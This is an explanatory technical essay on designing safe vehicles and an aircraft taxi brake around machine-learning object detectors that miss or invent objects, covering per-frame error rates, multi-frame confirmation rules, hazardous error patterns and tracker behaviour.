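# Designing safe systems around machine-learning perception that makes known errors

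## A detector that makes known errors, and the system around it

Machine-learning perception uses a trained model, usually a neural network, to turn sensor readings into information about the surroundings, such as that a pedestrian is ahead, the lane bends left, or a sign forbids entry. Driverless cars, drones and warehouse robots depend on it because nobody has managed to hand-write a rule that reliably picks out a person in an image. Engineers instead train the model on many labelled examples, adjusting it until its answers mostly match the labels. The finished model still makes mistakes. Its builders can estimate how often, but they cannot list in advance the scenes it will get wrong. They therefore have to design the rest of the machine so that mistakes at that rate do not cause accidents.

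### From camera to brakes

As a car approaches a pedestrian who is stepping off the kerb, its sensor takes a reading several times a second. The sensor may be a camera, a radar, or a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The detector, the learned part, returns a set of boxes for each reading, each with a label such as "pedestrian". A tracker links the boxes that seem to belong to one object over time, estimates where the object is heading, and maintains that estimate through short gaps in detection. The planner uses the tracker's estimates to choose what the car does next, and the actuators (brakes, steering, motor) carry it out. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) groups these steps into perception, planning and control, with the detector and tracker both under perception. Real vehicles have more components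 than this. The typical architecture reproduced in the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) has eight separate computer-vision components, and the modules that merge their outputs may also be learned.

Errors are counted by frame. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) define a frame as one input paired with its output, such as a single camera image and its set of boxes. A frame is a miss if the detector fails to report an object that is present, and a false alarm if it reports an object that is not there. Most detectors attach a score to every box, and engineers who lower the score needed for acceptance get fewer misses but more false alarms.

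The per-frame miss rate is the long-run share of frames containing an object in which the detector misses it. An encounter is an episode in which the system has to detect an object in time. If the camera takes ten images a second and a pedestrian is in view for two seconds before the car must brake, the encounter lasts 20 frames, and a detector with a 5 per cent miss rate will on average miss the pedestrian in one of them. That one miss probably does no harm. As Salay and colleagues point out, a miss close to the vehicle can be hazardous while the same error far away is benign, so the accident rate depends on more than the miss rate.

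An emergency brake for aircraft taxiing at an airport has the same chain and is simple enough to calculate with. Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues assessed its safety in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (2024), and Pai adapted the design at NASA's Ames Research Center in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025). A forward-facing camera films the taxiway. A pre-processing step converts the video into images like those the network was trained on, and the network checks each one for a "No Entry" sign. A fixed rule confirms the sign if the network detects it in enough of the frames in a 12-frame window, and a controller can then warn the crew or apply the brakes. Speed, braking power and pilot reaction time determine when the aircraft must start slowing down, which leaves time for 12 frames. Pilots still look out for the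 signs themselves, so the detector is an additional layer of protection.

### How a fixed network can have a failure probability

Once training has stopped, the network is a fixed function that always returns the same answer for the same image, right or wrong. Because nothing in it is random, it is slightly odd to say it has a "3 per cent miss rate". Aviation engineers assign failure probabilities to hardware but have traditionally refused to assign them to software. Instead, they control software errors by requiring more rigorous development where the consequences of failure are worse.

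Pai resolves the oddity by locating the randomness in the inputs. No aircraft photographs exactly the same scene twice; the light, the distance, the rain and the dirt on the sign all vary. Write $\Pr(x)$ for the probability that image $x$ is the one that arrives, and let $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ equal 1 if the network $f$ answers wrongly on $x$ and 0 if it answers correctly. Then

$$\Pr(\text{error}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

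which means: add up the probabilities of all the images that the network gets wrong.

Suppose a sign detector misses the sign in every image where the sun is directly behind it, and in no other image. At an airport where the sun is in that position in 3 per cent of sign images, the per-frame miss rate is 3 per cent. If the aircraft moves to an airport with west-facing taxiways and heavy evening traffic, where the share is 12 per cent, the miss rate rises to 12 per cent even though the network is unchanged.

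The failure probability therefore depends on both the network and its surroundings, and a miss rate means very little without a description of those surroundings. For this reason, engineers define an operational design domain, which states the conditions in which the system is meant to work. These can include places, times of day, weather, or states of the vehicle, such as its speed. One of the National Academies' examples is a driving system designed only for freeways, in daytime and in good weather. Calculating a failure probability with the sum above also requires the frequency of each kind of input within those conditions. If these frequencies change over the years, the miss rate changes too. A vehicle can also leave its domain without the system detecting it, because the component that recognises fog or failing light may itself be learned and fallible.

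### Broken parts, and working parts that fall short

ISO 26262, one of two international standards that divide up the ways perception can go wrong in road vehicles, covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses this division to classify sensor problems. A light detector that has lost sensitivity is a random hardware failure and a firmware crash is a systematic one, and both fall mainly under ISO 26262. When light scatters off airborne particles, however, the sensor is working properly, but the conditions have exposed a limit of what it can do.

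ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that such limits can cause even when the system has none of the faults treated in ISO 26262. Its introduction gives functions that use machine learning as an example. A performance insufficiency, in the standard's terms, is a technical capability that is too limited for some situation. It has no effect until a triggering condition, some specific feature of the situation, activates it. In ISO's own example, a car on a highway brakes hard because its emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead, although every part is working as designed. The inaccurate perception is the insufficiency, and the circumstance that made the sign look like a vehicle is the triggering condition.

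Faults and insufficiencies can overlap. A cracked lens is a fault, but if it lets in moisture that condenses, it becomes a visibility problem. ISO also acknowledges that an insufficiency could be called a systematic fault, in effect a bug, but keeps the categories apart because the remedies differ. That seems right for a learned detector. A programmer can usually fix an ordinary bug by correcting the lines responsible, but no particular line causes a detector to miss a pedestrian, and retraining the network on similar images may change its outputs on other images. The remedies also differ at the level of the whole vehicle. A second, identical camera helps if the first one dies but is almost no help against low sun, which blinds both.

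### Why better training does not close the gap

Training a better detector reduces errors, but training can't fix some of their causes. A distant figure in fog may leave too little trace in the image for anyone to identify, and no camera sees round a corner. Other causes come from learning itself. The National Academies list gaps in the training data, labelling mistakes, and a tendency of learning methods to do worst on rare cases, because common cases dominate the average that training improves. Models also pick up accidental regularities. For example, one system for telling bears from dogs treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Detectors in use will also keep encountering things that were not in any data set.

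The National Academies compare an accuracy of 97.0 per cent on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, with an error rate of $10^{-9}$, or one in a billion, a common expectation for safety-critical systems. The comparison is loose because the first figure is measured per photograph and the second is a target for a complete system. The 97 per cent also comes from a 2019 paper, while *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) puts the best score for a model's first guess on ImageNet at close to 91 per cent. With either accuracy figure, the gap is more than seven orders of magnitude.

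Road deaths give a more concrete comparison. In *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, Potter reports that the US road-safety regulator counted 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in the first half of 2026, or one death in about 98 million miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, driving that far would take about 3.3 million hours, and a camera taking ten images a second would record about 120 billion frames. If only one frame in a hundred contains somebody the car might hit, a detector with a 3 per cent miss rate would still miss a person in roughly 35 million frames for every death in ordinary traffic. If each of those misses led to a collision, the car would be unusable.

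Accuracy often improves with the size of the training set along a fairly regular curve. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector's error rate halves whenever its builders quadruple the data. Getting from 3 per cent to one in a billion would then take about 25 halvings, and therefore about $10^{15}$ times as much data. Even if the error rate fell considerably faster than this, reaching one in a billion would still take more images than anybody could collect and label.

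The detector's accuracy still matters. The National Academies also want learned components redesigned to maintain a verified accuracy across their whole domain. They treat the accuracy target as a trade-off between the cost of data, the remaining error rate, and the cost of handling errors elsewhere in the design. A system that can tolerate a 10 per cent miss rate can use a far cheaper detector than one that can tolerate only 0.1 per cent.

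### Counting errors over several frames

A system can absorb a detector's errors because an encounter usually offers more than one frame. The outcome then depends on how many frames the detector gets wrong, which depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. Errors are independent if knowing that one has occurred doesn't change the probability of another. Random noise that is drawn afresh in every image tends to produce independent errors.

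For independent errors the arithmetic is short. If the error probability in each frame is $p$, the probability of at least $k$ errors in $n$ frames is the binomial sum

$$\Pr(\text{at least } k \text{ errors}) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p^{i} (1-p)^{n-i}$$

Here $p^{i}(1-p)^{n-i}$ is the probability of one particular arrangement of $i$ errors and $n-i$ correct frames, and $\binom{n}{i}$ is the number of such arrangements. Suppose a detector misses an object in 10 per cent of frames, and the system fails only if the detector misses it in at least three frames out of five. Exactly three misses have probability $10 \times 0.001 \times 0.81 = 0.0081$, exactly four have $5 \times 0.0001 \times 0.9 = 0.00045$, and five have $0.00001$. The system's total failure probability is therefore 0.00856, or about one encounter in 117, compared with one frame in ten for the detector alone.

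A persistent error recurs in successive frames because its cause is still there. Ferreira and colleagues mention a pedestrian detector trained on summer images and then used on people in winter coats, and an overturned truck, which is a familiar object in an unfamiliar position. In the extreme case, the cause lasts for the whole encounter, so a detector that misses the first frame misses all five, and the probability of failure is again 10 per cent. Real detectors fall between this extreme and fully independent errors. Pai acknowledges that successive images from a taxiing aircraft are not independent, and uses the binomial sum only to set requirements, leaving engineers to verify the detector on real, correlated sequences.

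Engineers have five main means of tolerating the errors that remain:

- frames: the system combines several successive readings before it accepts or dismisses an object;
- margins: the planner keeps more distance, or less speed, than perfect perception would require;
- redundancy: a second sensor or model does the same job, preferably with different weaknesses;
- monitors: a separate component judges during operation whether the perception output deserves trust;
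- fallback: when it does not, the vehicle slows down, stops, or hands control to a person.

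## Which sequences of errors cause harm

Most single errors do not change how a vehicle moves. Engineers therefore work out which errors would cause a crash, and how many it would take, before choosing how to tolerate errors. They reason backwards from the crash to the detector.

### From a hazard back to the errors

Salay and colleagues call the result of this reasoning a hazardous misperception pattern. It pairs a driving situation, in which a particular wrong move by the vehicle leads to a crash, with all the sequences of perception errors that would cause that move. In one of their examples, a car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic turns when an oncoming car is too close to stop. The detector could cause this by missing the oncoming car over several frames or by placing it too far away. Analysis and experiment then show how many missed frames, or how large a position error,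 would cause the wrong turn. Errors about a parked car on the far side of the road are not part of the pattern, however frequent they are.

The probability of a crash through one pattern is a product of three factors:

$$\Pr(\text{crash}) = \Pr(\text{situation}) \times \Pr(\text{error sequence} \mid \text{situation}) \times \Pr(\text{crash} \mid \text{both})$$

The first factor describes the roads, and the third describes the vehicle and the other road users. Only the second normally changes when engineers retrain or replace the detector, so most of the analysis still applies to a new version. If the patterns do not overlap, engineers can add their probabilities and divide a safety budget among the patterns.

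Part of the budget has to cover situations that nobody listed. Salay and colleagues suggest starting from the US road-safety regulator's catalogue of pre-crash scenarios, which covers 99.4 per cent of reported light-vehicle crashes, and using the other 0.6 per cent as a basis for that part of the budget. But the catalogue describes crashes by human drivers, and driverless cars may crash in new ways.

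### How many misses it takes to hit a stopped car

Salay and colleagues quantified one pattern of errors. In their example, a car driving through a small city at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) approaches another car stopped in its lane. The detector, a network called PointPillars, finds objects in lidar sweeps ten times a second. The driving policy is to brake gently, at 2.01 m/s², and stop 4 m short of the obstacle. The car therefore has to start braking 34.7 m from the obstacle, and braking takes 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames.

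If the stopped car disappears from the perception output during those 5.5 seconds, the planner plans for a clear road, and in the worst case the moving car accelerates at up to 3.02 m/s². Once the stopped car reappears, the moving car can brake harder than before, but only up to 2.86 m/s². Using physics and simulation, Salay and colleagues found that the shortest interruption that causes a crash lasts 0.48 seconds, or five frames at ten frames a second, and begins 19.65 m from the stopped car.

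With 19.65 m left, the car has slowed to about 7.9 m/s. If it then accelerates for half a second, it reaches 9.4 m/s with 15.3 m left, but it needs 15.6 m to stop when braking at 2.86 m/s².

The tracker drops an object only after the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames, so five misses are not enough to cause a crash. The detector has to miss the stopped car at least 9 + 5 = 14 times in at most 55 frames. Some sequences with 14 or more misses are harmless, such as two separate runs of nine. Salay and colleagues nevertheless count every sequence with that many misses as a crash, which simplifies the calculation and makes it conservative.

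The number 14 depends on the whole vehicle. Braking at 2.86 m/s² is weak. An ordinary car can reach roughly 8 m/s² on a dry road. With that braking, the same equations give a maximum safe interruption of about 0.9 seconds, and the harmful number rises from 14 to 19.

The number falls if the system takes time to accept the stopped car again after losing it, because the system does not brake during those frames either. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes such a delay in simulated highway driving, where deliberate attacks caused the errors. When the system lost the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds, the controller treated it as a new object when it reappeared. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3 per cent of the runs ended in a collision.

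### From 14 misses to a crash probability

To estimate how often 14 misses would occur, Salay and colleagues measured the detector's miss rate on KITTI, a public set of driving recordings made around Karlsruhe in clear summer daylight. They used frames with a car directly ahead, and treated scenes with more than ten objects within 40 m separately because they expected more misses in crowded scenes. Because the number of frames was limited, they added a margin to each measured rate to get an upper bound at 99 per cent confidence. They then assumed that misses were independent and applied the binomial sum with $k = 14$ and $n = 55$.

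| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Upper bound on miss rate | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Probability of 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper bound on share of scenes | 0.973 | 0.043 |
| Contribution to the total | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The two contributions add up to 9.98 × 10⁻⁵, or about one crash in 10,000 encounters. Salay and colleagues assume that the car meets a stopped car every 500 m. It travels 1.11 m per frame, so an encounter ends in 0.0022 of all frames (1.11/500). Multiplying this fraction by the crash probability per encounter gives the final bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame.

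That small probability per frame is still too high for a car on the road. A car that has one encounter every 500 m and crashes in one of every 10,000 encounters crashes on average once every 5,000 km.

The bound may be far too pessimistic. Nearly nine-tenths of it comes from crowded scenes, where the detector's measured miss rate was lower than in ordinary ones. But the 67 crowded frames are too few to rule out a miss rate of 11 per cent. The bound is calculated from a sum that begins with the fourteenth power of the miss rate, which greatly magnifies the gap between 11 per cent and the measured rate. With the measured rates in place of the upper bounds, the probability of the pattern would be about 6 × 10⁻⁷ in ordinary scenes and 1 × 10⁻⁷ in crowded ones, or one crash in roughly 850,000 km. The easiest way to improve this safety argument is probably to record more crowded streets before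 changing the detector.

The assumption of independence, by contrast, tends to make the estimated crash probability too low. Salay and colleagues consider it appropriate for typical cars but not for unusual ones, because a detector that misses an unusual car once is likely to miss it in every later frame. If only one stopped car in 10,000 were like that, such cars would add as much to the crash probability as everything in the table.

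If every miss led to a crash, the same upper bounds would give about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per frame, about 700 times more than when counting sequences of misses. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, made this more pessimistic assumption when they reused the stopped-car case with a camera detector, and got 5.1 × 10⁻⁴.

Their detector would have gained little from the more lenient count, though, because it missed objects in about 23 per cent of frames, and the harmful pattern of 14 misses in 55 frames is only 25 per cent. At a 23 per cent miss rate, chance alone would produce that pattern in roughly 40 per cent of encounters. Allowing for sequences of misses helps only if the detector's usual miss rate is well below the rate that causes harm.

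### Different situations have different patterns

When an obstacle stays in the vehicle's path, the dangerous error pattern is a long gap between detections. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* by connecting Apollo, an open-source driving system, to a simulator and deleting objects from Apollo's input. The simulated car followed another vehicle towards a red light. The researchers varied the share of frames in which Apollo detected that vehicle and the length of the gaps between detections, and ran each setting at least 30 times.

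Collisions became rarer as the share of detections rose to about 75 per cent, and further increases made no difference. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more. Even with a low share of detections, the car could avoid a collision if each gap was short enough.

The result was different when a pedestrian walked across the road. The system detected the pedestrian in every frame but sometimes lost the link to the previous detection and treated the pedestrian as a new object. Without a history, it could not estimate the pedestrian's speed or predict that the pedestrian would cross the car's path. As the probability of losing the link approached one half, the car failed to brake. Piazzoni and colleagues compare this with a fatal collision between a test vehicle and a pedestrian in March 2018. The per-frame miss rate would have been zero throughout, so engineers who looked only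 for missed objects would not have found this pattern.

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, wrote requirements for another situation, a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at up to 60 km/h. They begin with a rule for the vehicle, which must stop if a pedestrian is crossing, and derive rules for the detector:

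- at 50 m from the crossing, it must identify pedestrians on the crossing or within a metre of it;
- it may miss an object in no more than one frame in five;
- it must place each pedestrian within 50 cm of their true position.

Gauerhof and colleagues base the distance on comfortable braking, which they take to be about 20 km/h per second. At that constant rate the car would stop in 25 m, so the 50 m leaves 25 m to spare. The limit on misses is based instead on the camera, which takes 30 images a second, and on the component that receives the detector's output, which ignores changes that last for a single frame. Gauerhof and colleagues did not calculate how many misses would cause the car to hit someone, but their limit is still stricter than the one for the stopped car. If it held in every group of five frames, the detector could miss an object at most 11 times in 55.

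The paper's own detector could not be checked against the limit because there was no way to evaluate it over sequences. Its single-image results were not encouraging. The miss rate, averaged over a range of false-alarm rates, was 29 per cent for all pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall and 47 per cent for those between 50 and 75 pixels. Small figures are often distant pedestrians, the ones the car has to detect at 50 m.

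*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) adapts these requirements, and makes them more exact, for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and runs in a simulator. In 99 per cent of sequences of five consecutive images, taken at ten a second, the detector must not miss any pedestrian within 80 m in more than one image. A separate requirement limits the miss rate within 50 m to 7 per cent.

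If misses were independent, a detector with a 7 per cent miss rate would break the sequence limit in about 4 per cent of sequences. To comply, it would need a miss rate of at most about 3.3 per cent. A team that tested only the per-frame miss rate could therefore pass a detector that fails the sequence limit.

### Braking for nothing

False alarms can also hurt people, because a car that brakes hard for an object that is not there may be hit from behind. Gauerhof and colleagues acknowledge that a vehicle should not stop unnecessarily, but leave this out of their analysis. Borg and colleagues list "ghost braking" as a separate hazard.

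They rate a missed pedestrian as very severe, but the driver is still in charge and can brake. They rate ghost braking as slightly less severe, though possibly fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it. They allow at most one false alarm per thousand images. An alarm with nothing on the radar does not trigger the brakes, so this limit applies only when the radar already reports an object less than four seconds from collision.

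How long a false alarm must last to cause harm depends mainly on the vehicle behind. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, calculated this for German motorways using drone footage of traffic. They found that a false alarm would have to last more than a second, and cause emergency braking throughout, to have noticeable consequences. At 130 km/h, a one-second false alarm can cause a severe or fatal injury only if the car behind is less than 20 m away, which is just over half a second of driving at that speed. They therefore counted only misses in their crash estimate.

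That simplification is reasonable for a first estimate of motorway risk, but it does not apply to the SMIRK brake, whose designers assume that it always brakes at full power. The stopped-car analysis has a similar gap, since it gives a limit for misses but does not address how often the car brakes without reason.

### Scoring errors one at a time

Working out a pattern for every situation takes a lot of analysis, and several researchers have looked for a quicker way to separate serious errors from harmless ones. Oboril and colleagues call an error safety-relevant if it changes the planner's safety decision. For a car following another, a miss or a distance error is relevant when

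$$d_{\text{perceived}} > d_{\text{safe}} > d_{\text{real}}$$

The gap therefore looks long enough when it is too short. If the detector misses the other vehicle altogether, the perceived distance is infinite.

Oboril and colleagues applied the test to PointPillars on 1.4 hours of recordings, assuming that every missed vehicle was standing still. They found three misses that could have led to severe injury, lasting 17 frames in total. Treating each frame as a new error, they estimated one severe crash every 25 minutes. If they had counted three errors instead of 17, the same model would have given one every 2.4 hours. They acknowledge that their model gives the same rate for one miss lasting 500 frames as for 100 misses lasting five frames each, although the consequences are very different.

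Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, group consecutive errors about the same object and ask how much effort the vehicle would need to avoid a collision. For a miss, they record the hardest braking required at any moment while the object remained undetected. For a false alarm, they first calculate the braking that the imaginary object would demand in each frame:

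$$a = \frac{\Delta v^2}{2\,(R - \Delta v\, t)}$$

Here $\Delta v$ is the speed at which the car approaches the object, $R$ is the distance to it, and $t$ is the reaction time, set at 0.3 seconds. A car travelling at 8 m/s towards a stationary phantom 25 m away would need to brake at 1.4 m/s². The average braking is then multiplied by the duration of the false alarm.

In one recording, a phantom object stayed in front of the car for 19 seconds. Avoiding it never required braking harder than 1.6 m/s², but its total score was 7.2 m/s (about 26 km/h). The total is better read as an index than as a real loss of speed, because the worst false alarm in the study scored 200 m/s, which is faster than a car can drive.

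Kaul and colleagues applied these measures to three detection systems on two public driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. They called a miss critical if it required braking at 4 m/s² or more, and a false alarm critical if it slowed the car by at least 2.5 m/s. Between 65 and 93 per cent of errors fell below these thresholds, which supports the idea that most errors are harmless. But the remainder is not small. One system that combines lidar and camera had 919 critical misses among 3,865 missed cars on nuScenes.

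Many of those 919 are probably harmless too. The method first checks whether a collision is physically possible, but it doesn't account for lanes or road layout, so it can include a car on the opposite carriageway. In about 90 per cent of the critical misses of cars on nuScenes, the missed car was outside the path of the car carrying the sensors. The labels are also somewhat arbitrary. The matching limit is 2 m, so a car detected 2.1 m from its true position counts as a miss.

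Errors below the thresholds are not proven safe either. Kaul and colleagues used recordings, so no planner responded to the errors and the errors could not affect what happened next. They recommend the scores for finding failures that deserve a closer look, but say the scores are not suitable for safety certification. *EPSM* (2025) proposes a score that covers both lane and object detection, because an error in one can change how dangerous an error in the other is. Neither kind of score gives the probability of a crash. Calculating that still requires knowing how often each situation occurs and how often the error sequences that cause harm occur in it.

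## Requiring several frames to agree

The simplest way to keep an error in a single frame from triggering the brakes is to wait for more than one frame. A confirmation rule accepts an object only if the detector reported it in at least $k$ of the last $n$ frames. Radar engineers worked out such rules in the 1950s to distinguish weak aircraft echoes from noise. The two looked the same in any single pulse, but aircraft echoes kept coming from roughly the same place, while noise mostly didn't. For cameras, as for radar, a stricter choice of $k$ and $n$ rejects more false alarms, but it also rejects more real objects and takes longer to accept the rest.

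### From a safety budget to a miss rate

The emergency brake for taxiing aircraft has 12 frames to confirm a "No Entry" sign. Pai derives the rest of the rule from the harm a failure could do. A missing warning counts as a minor failure because the pilots also watch for signs, and US aviation guidance allows minor failures a probability of up to $10^{-3}$ per flight hour. Dmitriev and colleagues had already used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of component failures that lead to a hazard, to divide this allowance among the parts of the system. They allotted $4 \times 10^{-4}$ per flight to signs that go unconfirmed because of misses. Assuming an aircraft meets two such signs per flight halves this figure to $2 \times 10^{-4}$, which Pai uses as the safety budget for one taxi operation.

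If the rule requires six detections, it fails when the detector misses the sign in seven or more of the 12 frames. If misses are independent, the failure probability is the binomial sum with $k = 7$ and $n = 12$. At a miss rate of 0.1, the probability of exactly seven misses is $792 \times 10^{-7} \times 0.59 = 4.7 \times 10^{-5}$. Exactly eight misses add $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$, and the remaining terms are negligible. The total is $5.0 \times 10^{-5}$, or one failure in 20,000 encounters, which is a quarter of the budget. The failure probability reaches the full budget at a miss rate of 0.124.

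Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 and a rule that confirms a sign after six detections. Setting the limit at 0.1 rather than 0.124 leaves room for error in measuring the rate. Current methods can easily produce a detector that misses one sign image in ten. If the misses are independent, such a detector combined with the rule fails only once in 20,000 encounters.

Pai also limits the share of misses in a 12-frame window to 0.187, which is the expected share plus one standard deviation. This requirement is harder to interpret because it could apply to every window or to the average across windows. If it applies to every window, it allows two misses but not three. A detector with independent misses at the permitted rate of 0.1 would have three or more in about 11 per cent of windows, and nearly all of those windows would still confirm the sign, so the limit would reject detectors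 that comfortably meet the safety budget. If it applies to the average, it adds nothing, because it is looser than the requirement on the miss rate.

Dmitriev and colleagues had set a more lenient target for the same brake, a miss rate of up to 0.19 with five detections required. Pai reports that they calculated it with the Poisson distribution, an approximation to the binomial, and calls the justification weak. For those values, the binomial sum gives a failure probability of $4.0 \times 10^{-4}$, which matches the original budget but is twice the halved budget that Pai uses. With five detections, the halved budget would allow a miss rate of up to about 0.17.

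### What a stricter rule buys

Accepting a sign after a single detection minimises misses but causes too many false alarms. If the detector reports a sign that is not there in 5 per cent of frames, independently each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in 12 frames is $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46 per cent. The table shows the results for stricter rules, assuming all errors are independent.

| Detections required in 12 frames | Highest miss rate within the budget | Failure to confirm at a 10% miss rate | False confirmation at a 5% false-alarm rate |
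|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 1 × 10⁻¹² | 46% |
| 3 | 30% | 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 51 |
| 5 | 17% | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 5,400 |
| 6 | 12% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 90,000 |
| 7 | 8% | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 2 million |

The one-in-90,000 chance of a false confirmation applies to a single window, so it understates the risk over a whole taxi. A real sign gives the system one window that matters, but an aircraft on an empty taxiway goes through a new window with every frame. At ten frames a second, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would produce a false confirmation about once every five and a half hours of taxiing. If an aircraft taxis for ten minutes per flight, that is one flight in 33.

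Pai treats a false alert and a missing alert as two forms of the same malfunction and limits it to $10^{-3}$ per flight hour, or one in 250 four-hour flights. The false alerts alone would exceed this limit about eightfold. Engineers could meet it by lowering the false-alarm rate to about 3.5 per cent. They could also require seven detections, but then the miss rate would have to fall from 12 to 8 per cent. Pai leaves false alarms to later work and acknowledges that omitting them makes the requirements too optimistic.

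Engineers can choose $k$ together with the minimum score at which the detector accepts a box, since a higher $k$ removes many of the false alarms that a lower minimum lets in. The best combination depends on how much harm a false confirmation would do. A false alert that stops an aircraft on a taxiway causes a delay, but one that makes it abandon its take-off at high speed may send it off the end of the runway.

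A confirmation rule is very good at removing errors that last for one frame, even severe ones. In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) simulated memory faults in object detectors. In the worst cases, a single flipped bit produced more than 100 false objects in an image or erased about 90 per cent of the correct detections. If the bit is correct again for the next image, this will hardly affect a rule that requires six frames in 12 to agree. But when they simulated a permanently stuck bit, false objects persisted through the video and covered up to 83 per cent of the image. Such objects would pass any confirmation rule because they appear in frame after frame.

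### The cost of each frame in metres

The available distance determines the number of frames. The brake must find a sign from no more than 85 m away, and the aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 m/s). It travels 46 m in the three seconds the pilot needs to react and another 20 m while braking at 6 m/s². That leaves 19 m, or 1.2 seconds, for the 12 frames. Each frame takes about a tenth of a second, during which the aircraft travels 1.6 m. Even if the detector finds the sign in every frame, six detections use up more than 9 m.

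If errors are independent, extending the window to 16 frames and requiring eight detections raises the highest acceptable miss rate from 12.4 to about 15 per cent and reduces false confirmations to about one in three million windows. But the detector then has to start finding the sign at 91 m, where the sign is smaller in the image and the miss rate is probably higher.

Slowing from 30 to 25 knots gives the system about 25 frames, twice as many as before. Reaction and braking together take 52 m instead of 66 m, and the aircraft covers the remaining 33 m more slowly. A faster camera would also provide more frames over the same distance, but images taken closer together are more alike, so the detector is more likely to repeat its mistakes.

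On the road, a vehicle travels farther during each frame of delay. A car at 130 km/h covers 3.6 m between frames at ten frames a second, so it travels almost 22 m while waiting for six frames.

### Rules that use the order of the frames

Pai's rule does not depend on the order of detections. Some systems instead require several detections in a row, which is simple to program because the system only has to store one counter and reset it at every miss. However, these resets can cause the system to miss signs. A detector with a 10 per cent miss rate has only an 85 per cent chance of finding a sign in six consecutive frames out of 12, so a system with this requirement would miss about one sign in seven.

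Requiring three detections in a row is more reasonable, but it still fails to confirm a real sign in about one in 680 windows and confirms a false one in about one in 840. Requiring any five detections in 12 frames reduces those rates to one in 290,000 and one in 5,400. The consecutive rule can be faster, since it can confirm an object after three frames.

A running score keeps some of that speed without discarding all the evidence at the first miss. The score starts at zero, rises with each detection and falls with each miss, but never drops below zero. The system accepts the object when the score crosses a threshold. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) uses such a score, called CUSUM (cumulative sum), to check vehicles that share their detections with one another. Its score rises when a vehicle repeatedly omits an object or reports one that matches no known object, and it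 retains evidence across occasional interruptions. Crossing the threshold triggers a closer assessment instead of an immediate verdict, which is appropriate because the score can also rise by chance.

### Updating the probability that an object exists

Bayesian updating provides a principled way to choose how much each detection or miss should count. The system keeps an estimate of the odds that an object exists and multiplies them after each frame:

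$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{detector's output} \mid \text{object present})}{\Pr(\text{detector's output} \mid \text{no object})}$$

If a detector has a 10 per cent miss rate and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, each detection multiplies the odds that a sign is present by $0.90/0.05 = 18$. Each frame without a detection divides them by $0.95/0.10 = 9.5$. If the odds of a sign at some place start at 1 to 1,000, one detection raises the probability to 1.8 per cent, two to 24 per cent, three to 85 per cent and four to 99 per cent. If the detector then detects nothing in the fifth frame, the probability drops to 92 per cent.

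If the error rates stay constant and the system always waits for all 12 frames, the final odds depend only on the number of detections, so this method is just another way of counting. With initial odds of 1 to 1,000, it takes seven detections to make the sign more likely than not. Updating is more useful when the system can decide early or when the error rates vary. If the detector misses half of all distant signs, a distant miss should divide the odds by 1.9 instead of 9.5. An airport map could also raise the initial odds where it shows a sign.

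But multiplying the odds in this way treats every frame as independent evidence. If a reflection looks like a sign for four frames in a row, the system assigns a 99 per cent probability to a sign that does not exist. A fixed counting rule can also accept the false sign, but it does not produce a precise-looking probability that the planner might rely on.

### Finding an object and keeping it

A tracker needs one rule for deciding when a new object is real (track initiation) and another for deciding when an object it already follows has gone (part of track maintenance). A typical tracker opens a provisional track at the first detection and confirms it with a rule like those above. In later frames, it predicts where the object should be, looks for a detection nearby, and corrects its estimate of position and speed. When there is no detection, it coasts, which means it moves the estimated position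 forward at the last estimated speed. It deletes the track after a set number of consecutive misses.

The deletion rule can require many more frames than the initiation rule, because a confirmed object is unlikely to vanish. The tracker in the stopped-car example drops an object only after nine consecutive misses. If misses are independent and occur at a rate of 10 per cent, the probability of missing an object in nine given consecutive frames is one in a billion.

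Waiting many frames before dropping an object also has drawbacks. Nine frames at ten a second take 0.9 seconds, and in that time a vehicle braking at 8 m/s² falls more than 3 m behind the position predicted from a constant speed. Phantom objects also last longer, because the tracker keeps a confirmed one for almost a second after the last false alarm. Oboril and colleagues estimate that a false alarm becomes dangerous on a motorway when it causes a second of hard braking, and coasting alone can account for most of that second.

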